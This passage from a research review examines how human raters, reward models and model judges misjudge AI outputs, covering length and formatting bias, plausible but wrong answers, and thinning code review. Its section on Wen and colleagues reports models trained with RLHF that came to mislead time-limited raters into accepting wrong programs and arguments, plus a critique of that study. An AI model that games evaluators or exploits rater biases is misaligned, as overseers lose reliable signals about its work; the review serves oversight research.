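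Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it. ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mostly changed the style:

| | LLaMA | After imitation training | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
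| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one machine-learning method improves on another. Each answer opens with an overview, lists the differences, and ends with a summary. Gudibande and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely wrong, but most crowd workers would have had no way to tell.

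The researchers conclude that raters without expertise or much time may miss such errors, but they didn't measure this. Nobody checked for mistakes in the answers to the 255 requests, and many of those requests may not have depended on the kind of fact that Natural Questions tests. The 70 percent includes ties, so it doesn't show that raters preferred the imitation. The ratings did reflect some real differences, since both they and the benchmark scores rose with the size of the underlying model. GPT-4's ratings of the answers showed the same pattern, so a model used as a rater may be influenced in the same way.

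### Chatbots of 2025

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in four newer chatbots: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's Le Chat. (The study's overview table lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two, but the results are for these four.) Three academics rated the chatbots' answers to 23 prompts in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts judged the answers independently, then reviewed the ratings.

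The evaluators missed some plain errors. Le Chat answered a question about refunds for a delayed bus with airline rules and a wrong number for the bus company, and no evaluator reported either mistake. DeepSeek's account of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal scored close to 5 out of 5 despite 48 missing sources. In the last round, the form included a direct question about errors, and some prompts concerned things that didn't exist, such as a new UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, and no evaluator objected. The analysts considered the list misleading speculation, though some readers would find it useful background.

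Oliveira and colleagues conclude that fluent language, dense text and numerous references led the evaluators to accept wrong answers, but the researchers give no detection rate and had no plainly worded versions of the same answers for comparison. The evaluators also marked down some correct answers with credible sources, and their relevance scores on one travel question included the lowest, middle and highest, so they did not trust everything that read well.

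Overload could explain many of the misses. In the first round, the evaluators scored every answer on more than a dozen criteria and often confused them, such as correctness with depth. Both evaluators and analysts reported an overwhelming mental load, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results. They also note that the group was small, specialized and from a single university. The evaluators had an advantage over ordinary crowd workers because they study AI's effects in their own research fields and knew the experiment's purpose, but they still missed some of these errors.

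## How length affects which answer raters prefer

Raters often choose the longer of two answers. In the pairs that Xu and colleagues gave their experts, the longer answer won 68 percent of the time. The experts may have wanted the extra information in those answers, or the answers may have looked more thorough just because they were longer. A model trained on such choices learns to include more information if that is what raters reward, but learns to pad its answers if they reward length itself.

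### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between pairs of replies. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise.

The ordinary ranking gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strength, just as a reward model predicts choices from the difference in reward. Style control adds terms for visible differences between the two replies:

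P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄

Here x₁ is the difference in length, and the other three are differences in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520. LMSYS fits the strengths and the γ coefficients to the votes together. Each β then estimates how a chatbot would do if its rivals' replies had the same length and formatting.

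| Differences included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

LMSYS normalizes the differences before fitting. If this means dividing each by its standard deviation, x₁ = 1 is a fairly ordinary gap in length. At that gap, if two equally strong chatbots give replies with the same formatting, the longer reply wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56 percent. Doubling the gap raises this to 62 percent.

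The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length. Longer replies tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length or something correlated with it.

An advantage of 56 to 44 is small for a single vote, but it can move a chatbot a long way in a crowded ranking. The first five chatbots in this table shared sixth place before the adjustment:

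| Chatbot | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length alone, although length has the largest coefficient. The size of the adjustment depends on both the coefficient and how much a chatbot's replies differ from its rivals', and Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than they did.

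Raters also favored longer replies in a more recent study. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people chatting with one model occasionally compared its next reply with another model's. A reply won 67 percent of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These raw rates partly reflect which models wrote the long replies, and 2,000 tokens is a very large gap. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 both rose from second to first.

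### Length and content go together

A positive length coefficient doesn't prove that voters made mistakes. Suppose they care only about how many useful points a reply makes, and the longer reply makes more of them in 56 percent of pairs and fewer in the rest. The longer reply will then win 56 percent of the time, as in the example above, even though no voter pays attention to length.

The strength terms don't solve this problem, because β describes a chatbot's average performance. If a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step on one question but not on another, the first reply may be both longer and better than usual. The formula has no term for the quality of a particular reply, so it attributes some of the improvement to length. LMSYS gives this example and describes its analysis as observational. If raters prefer longer replies largely for their content, style control overcorrects and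 scores chatbots that consistently give fuller replies too low.

Scale AI found that users more often chose the reply that took longer to load. The company suggests that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could explain the result.

An analysis of rater preferences can also mislead if it ignores what the user asked for. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an extension of style control to emojis and tone, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them, so the votes reflect those requests rather than a general preference for rudeness. Similarly, someone who asks for a detailed explanation has good reason to prefer a long one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) mentions such requests and leaves open whether human preferences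 would be independent of length even without bias.

### What a controlled comparison needs

To isolate the effect of length, researchers could give raters two versions of the same answer, one longer but making the same claims. They would have to check that the extra words add no information or errors. The formatting and tone would also have to match, since a longer answer may sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers get higher scores. Half of the raters should see the long version first.

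An even split would still not mean that length had no effect. Padding wastes the reader's time, so an unbiased rater should usually choose the shorter version. If half choose the longer one, either they don't mind padding or length is influencing some of them. A second comparison, between answers of equal length with different amounts of information, would show how strongly the same raters respond to content.

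It also helps to set the quality of the answers before anyone rates them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and practicing attorneys compared them in pairs. The attorneys' choices matched the intended order 67 percent of the time. If each level included a short and a long version, this method could separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

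LMSYS announced in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Scale AI's 2025 data are still observational, so neither its votes nor LMSYS's can show how much length matters when content stays the same.

### When people prefer shorter answers

WebGPT's crowd workers often gave conciseness as a reason for their choice, so at least some raters hold unnecessary length against an answer. People may also want different lengths for different requests. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people often prefer short answers on simple tasks. The paper tested 76 models on 304 requests for which a word, a line of code or a brief request for clarification is enough. The typical amount of unnecessary text varied about tenfold between models. Nobody rated these answers for preference, but the cited research suggests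 that a single length coefficient can average over requests where people want longer answers and requests where they want shorter ones.

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, found that answers with higher human scores were only slightly longer on average. They considered the trend too small to be a concern. Fifteen native Korean speakers used a 1-to-5 scale to score 31 models' answers to 90 prompts about Korea. They spent about two and a half minutes on each answer and had to justify their scores.

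The raters had a scoring rubric and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Knowing what a good answer contains may have made them less likely to treat length as a sign of quality. But the weak relation between length and score could have other causes. The two raters of an answer gave it the same score only 52 percent of the time, and random disagreement weakens any correlation. The models also ranged from 1.3 billion to over 100 billion parameters. If some of the weakest models rambled, their long, bad answers could have hidden a preference by raters for longer answers among the better ones.

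### How length enters training

Length can affect a reward model much more strongly than it affects the people who supplied the labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to models based on Llama 7B, using three sets of preferences: human comparisons from WebGPT, votes on Stack Exchange answers, and dialogue replies that a model had deliberately written to be good or bad.

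To test whether training improved answers or only made them longer, the researchers grouped the answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. If training improved answers of a given length, rewards should rise within the ranges.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
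| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, training raised the average reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 0.02 figure is shaky because answers from before and after training were rarely similar in length. When the researchers penalized drift from the starting model more heavily, which kept the answers shorter, length still accounted for all but 15 percent of the gain.

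They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length formula gives the highest reward to answers of a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. On that dataset, the model trained with the formula beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, almost as often as the 58 percent for a model trained with the usual reward model. On the other two datasets, the model trained with the formula won one percentage point more often than the one trained with the reward model.

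OpenAI models imitating human raters made these comparisons, so they don't show what people would have preferred. The simulated raters may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of the WebGPT comparisons. Those answers averaged 141 tokens, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, and that the model therefore reached the target length by being more descriptive.

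The researchers trace the problem mainly to the reward models. In WebGPT's comparisons, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model predicted the raters' choices 61.5 percent of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little from the raters except their slight preference for length, though balancing may also have left it with fewer examples to learn from.

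Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation, to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5 percent. A reward model therefore doesn't need to rely so heavily on length to predict these raters' choices.

Optimization can then amplify even a small preference for length. Suppose a reward model scored the longer of two otherwise equal replies 0.249 higher, matching Chatbot Arena's length coefficient. With the drift penalty of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the longer reply by about 500. Real training doesn't reach that optimum.

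### Reward models that penalize length

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. For each grade-school math problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and an expanded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scores answers by correctness should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

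The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer, so it was evidently rewarding length rather than correctness. Several of the recent models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A reader might reasonably dislike a 477-word answer to a simple sum, but should still prefer it to a wrong answer.

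To reduce the bias without retraining, the researchers looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a vector p. They then removed that component from each answer's activations h before the model computed its reward:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

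This narrowed the gap between short and long answers. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

One of the overcorrected Skywork models still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, although it penalized long answers in the math test. RewardBench 2 mixes many kinds of request, and longer answers may be better for some of them. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Length now seems to affect the choice among answers to one prompt much less than it did with the reward models of 2023, though the two studies used different prompts and measures.

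### Models as judges

General-purpose models used as judges seem to favor longer answers more than people do. On a test sample from LFQA-HP-1M, Jahan and colleagues counted 248 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o preferred the longer one, and 171 pairs with the reverse. The counts were 248 and 184 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and closer to even for Llama 4 Scout. Most of the human preferences were Reddit and Stack Exchange votes rather than careful ratings.

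*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models judging medical answers, found that answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of questions and up to 3 places higher in longer conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them, but the longer answers may still have ranked higher because they covered more.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one of the models that wrote the answers wrote 2.3 times as much as another, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a question, the answer that met more of the criteria was usually longer, but the wordier model did not meet more criteria overall. These answers were only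 a few hundred characters long, and a judge without a list of criteria might rely more on length.

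## Programs and arguments judged under time limits

Programs should be easier to judge than prose because a rater can run them, and researchers with enough tests can say fairly confidently whether a program works. But raters rarely have time to write that many tests, and a program that passes two or three simple ones can still fail on harder inputs.

### Wrong answers that programmers accepted

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 programming questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers spent 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer, comparing ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers and with documentation. They found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers.

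Twelve people, eleven of them students, had 20 minutes to rate ChatGPT's answer and a human answer to as many of eight questions as they could. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. The participants could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look the questions up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They got through about five questions each, or about two minutes per answer, and failed to recognize a wrong answer 39 percent of the time.

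The 39 percent figure is imprecise. The participants rated 56 pairs of answers. If about five eighths of those pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer, the figure is based on about 35 verdicts, and its margin of error is about 16 points either way.

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed an error, seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, but participants who said they knew a topic well overlooked errors about as often as those who didn't. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of expertise.

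The kind of error probably mattered too. In the larger set of answers, 48 percent of the code errors were logic errors, 39 percent were misuse of a library or function, and only 2 percent were syntax errors. Running a program exposes a syntax error at once, but exposes a logic error only if the rater tries an input that triggers it. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation.

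Participants preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time. Ten named correctness as a main reason, eight named qualities such as conciseness and completeness, and six named language style. Of those six, four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured style and two preferred the casual style of the human answers.

When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that they were drawn to wrong answers, because five of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong, and someone choosing among them without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63 percent of the time. The difference could be chance in a sample this small. Participants did notice many of the errors, since on a 5-point scale they rated ChatGPT's answers 3.2 for correctness on average and the human answers 4.4.

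### Ten minutes for a program, three for an argument

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured rater error on a larger scale, before and after training with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model wrote a program to solve a programming exercise, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the exercise, 34 on average. In the other, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer.

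The models were from 2023 and 2024 and were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For both tasks the researchers sampled 250 questions and showed raters a model's output from before or after the training. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which model had written the output.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had up to 10 minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the arguments and had 3 minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 people for the programs and 45 for the arguments, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for instance by agreeing with every argument or submitting reasons that ChatGPT seemed to have written.

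Raters had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could search a passage for evidence but couldn't read it through, and on average they used all their time. The programmers averaged 9 minutes or slightly more, so many of them probably reached their time limit too.

Raters stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and confidence above 50 percent counted as acceptance. For the arguments, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The table gives the results in percent. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted.

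| | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |
| Arguments, specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Arguments, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |

With two possible answers, random guessing is wrong half the time. The people judging arguments did only slightly better than that before RLHF, and they did worse after RLHF with the specific reward model. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programmers and for more than 70 percent of the people who judged arguments, so a few careless raters cannot account for the increases.

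Raters also agreed with each other about programs more than they agreed with the correct answer. The correlation between two raters' verdicts was 0.63, compared with 0.49 between a rater's verdict and the full set of tests. Whether a program passed the two simplest tests predicted the verdicts better, with a correlation of 0.59. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. People who check programs in the same limited way tend to accept the same faulty ones.

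The payment scheme encouraged raters to sound certain. For each program, a correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one earned $1, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. A rater guessing at random would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. The error rates are less affected, because raters still earned more by being right.

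### What survives the criticism of the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic. They published the critique in the blog track of ICLR, the conference that had accepted the original paper.

The most serious problems concern the arguments. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model that had to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Even if they had rewarded correct answers, the model they trained could rarely have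 found them.

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training in this corrected setup raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas training in the original setup had left it at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

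Part of this difference came from the other changes. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the improvement in accuracy. Because their computing budget was limited, they corrected only this setting and didn't retrain with the specific reward model, which also lacked the passages.

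The programming task had a milder version of this issue. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain this model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The original researchers replied that the missing text was part of the design. A person with a few minutes can't check a long passage for every answer, so they gave the reward model similarly limited information. They added that training software commonly cuts inputs and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may have to do it. This is a reasonable defense of a weak reward model, although the study's raters could see the passage. It is less convincing for the model that wrote the arguments, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to show that model the text it was answering questions about. The paper also presented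 its training as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned none of these choices.

The critique concerns how the models were trained, so it does not invalidate the error rates measured before RLHF. The raters' verdicts on real outputs were checked against known answers, and they were wrong for 31 percent of the programs and 41 to 43 percent of the arguments. The arguments may be unusual if the model that wrote them had also seen only the start of each passage, but the raters still had to decide whether the chosen answer was right.

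The error rates after training show how often people misjudged those particular outputs, but they no longer show that RLHF with adequate information would make raters err more. For arguments, the one corrected setting suggests the opposite, since a model that can find the right answer has less to gain from defending a wrong one. For programs, the question is open. Nobody has repeated the human judgments with the corrected models.

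Even the surviving figure for programs needs a baseline. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35 percent, close to the original result. A rater who rejected every program without reading it would therefore have been wrong about 35 percent of the time, nearly as good as the actual 31 percent, but those verdicts would contain no information. The error rate and false positive rate together imply that the real raters accepted roughly 65 percent of the correct programs and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so a model could learn something from their verdicts. After RLHF, the same calculation gives 58 percent of the correct programs and 48 percent of the wrong ones.

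### Fifty minutes per program

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study can't show how many errors the raters would have caught with more time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives one indication. In that OpenAI study, people took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code.

The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4 percent. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find.

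Unaided reviewers caught substantially fewer of these bugs than did ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that the researchers had trained to criticize code. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments; they sometimes didn't know the subject, such as a particular Python library; and some of the bugs were hard to find.

More time would help with the first of these reasons but not much with the second. A reviewer who doesn't know that a function behaves oddly on empty input can look at the line for an hour and still think it is correct. The first reason was also partly a choice, since reviewers decided how much to write. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a review made, the more likely it was to include the bug. The models' longer reviews caught more bugs than the human ones, but they also contained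 many more trivial complaints and invented bugs, so people were wrong less often about what they reported.

The inserted bugs were probably harder to spot than average. Contractors had to check that a model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. People also found the inserted bugs harder to spot than the bugs contractors had caught in ordinary work. The low catch rate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers miss most bugs in ordinary model-written code. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider these reviewers typical of the contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

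CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" during ChatGPT's training, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious problem in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized, and some reviewers may have believed wrong critiques. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer without critiques adds little when the first has missed something.

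### Longer changes and busier reviewers

The code in these studies was short. Wen's programs could be at most 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines. McAleese and colleagues describe theirs as typically quite short, with no multi-file projects to explore, and they didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are common in real software and hard to pinpoint. In a later post about its code reviewer, OpenAI said that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. It said a reviewer needs access to the whole project and the ability to run it. Human reviewers also need both, as well as enough time to use them.

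Neither study varied the length of the code, so neither shows how the share of bugs that people find changes with program length. Records from software projects show how much attention reviewers give to larger amounts of code, but not how many bugs they miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI, and 46 percent as many on changes with no detected AI use. The drop in both groups suggests a cause besides AI authorship, such as busier reviewers, although the detection methods miss some AI use. The code may also have contained less to object to.

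He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one mid-sized maker of business software in more detail. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes, mostly with tools based on Claude models.

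| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many others without commenting. The volume and the shares in the table imply that the number of changes on which no person commented roughly quadrupled.

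Reviewers probably read each change less thoroughly than before, because the changes were longer and there were twice as many to review. Rewarding engineers for the number of changes they merge also gives them little reason to review a colleague's code carefully. Still, an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

Other studies are more encouraging about how much review AI-written changes receive. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of changes by AI agents that projects merged without review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 percent for human-written changes. Projects that skipped some reviews did so more often for tests than for bug fixes, which suggests they were choosing where to spend their reviewers' time. *How Do AI Coding Agents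 Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review.

Some of these findings are compatible with the decline in comments per line, because a long change can get more comments than a short one but fewer per line. He and colleagues likewise found about 9 percent more human comments on AI-written changes than on others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Both *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also found that projects merged AI-written changes faster than human-written ones, whereas at the company in He's study, AI-written changes took about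 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. None of these figures measures what the reviewers overlooked.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of changes at He's company that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It might have risen if weaker review had let many more bugs through. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say that it can't rule out some loss of quality.

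A revert requires someone to notice the problem and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. The revert rate is therefore roughly the share of changes with a serious defect multiplied by the share of those defects that end in a revert. If 5 percent of changes are defective and developers revert 40 percent of these, the revert rate is 2 percent. If defects rise to 8 percent but developers revert only 25 percent of them, the rate is still 2 percent. Developers could plausibly revert a smaller share of defects when they read less of the code, since fewer of them would recognize where a fault came from.

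Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. In the researchers' model, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The extra fixes may have addressed old bugs that nobody had found time for or bugs in the new code, and the company's records don't show which. The researchers checked whether developers were more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and found no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the check couldn't show whether a fix touched the same files, and it missed bugs that surfaced later or were fixed by the developer's colleagues.

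Even the number of reverts per developer rose, by a factor of about 1.4. The revert rate fell only because the total number of changes rose faster. This may be worse for customers, who are affected by the number of faults rather than the rate.

The study also found that AI-written changes were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This means only that developers seldom labeled reverts as AI-written. It isn't a sign of quality, because it doesn't measure how often developers had to undo AI-written changes.

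On the other hand, revert rates may have stayed flat because reducing human review did no harm. The automated reviewers may have caught the bugs that people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer bugs. Human review may also never have caught many of the bugs that lead to reverts, so reducing it would have little effect on the rate. In that case, the flat rate would show that the old reviews were no more effective than the new ones, but not that either was adequate.

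The merge rate is even weaker evidence. A change gets merged when reviewers approve it, so a high merge rate can result from good code or from reviewers who approve almost everything. Judging the reviewers by it would be like judging Wen's raters by the share of programs they accepted, without knowing which programs worked.

The company could measure review quality more directly by paying experienced engineers to look for defects in a random sample of merged changes, with no time limit. If they found more serious defects per line in changes that colleagues had approved without comment than in those with comments, the decline in comments would be a real loss. Reviewers probably comment more on changes that look risky, so the comparison would have to match changes of similar size and purpose. The company could also plant known bugs in a test copy of the code, as McAleese's contractors did,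 and count how many a busy reviewer finds in a 30-line change and in a 300-line one.

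## Research reports judged by experts

A deep-research system answers a question by searching the web over many rounds and writing a long report with citations. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 questions from specialists in 22 fields to such systems from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI in April and May 2025. The reports can run to dozens of pages, and there is no standard answer to compare them with.

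Google's reports contained an average of 111 statements that the cited pages supported, according to a model that checked them. These were about 81 percent of the cited statements, so a typical report had roughly 135 cited statements. At the pace of LongEval's raters, who took 41 seconds per clause, checking them all would take over an hour and a half. It would probably take longer, because LongEval's raters checked every clause against the same text, while each citation in a report can lead to a different page.

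Du and colleagues say that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes per report. Their raters spent an average of about an hour and a half on four reports, or 22 minutes each, which left little time to check citations.

### Five experts and 600 pairs of reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI tested how well experts agree about such reports and how well automated scores match their judgments. They used computer science questions that real users had asked, and hired five experts through Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had judged computer science texts before.

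For each of 200 questions, two experts each read three reports and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems: OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, Elicit, Storm, and two of the institute's own. Ranking three reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes, or about 16 minutes per report, for a total of more than 300 hours.

Each ranking of three reports gives three pairs, so there were 600 pairs in all. The pairs are not independent, because an expert who ranks report A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

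The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0 percent of the pairs. Xu's experts agreed about 80 percent of the time on answers of a few hundred words, but they had to pick a winner.

### Ties and chance agreement

Allowing ties lowers the agreement expected by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert prefers the first report in 40 percent of pairs, prefers the second in 40 percent, and calls 20 percent ties. Chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and

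kappa = (0.55 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.30

If only 10 percent of the verdicts were ties, kappa would be about 0.23. Both figures are below the kappa of roughly 0.60 that corresponds to 80 percent agreement on a forced choice. So even after allowing for ties, the experts agreed less about research reports than Xu's experts did about short answers.

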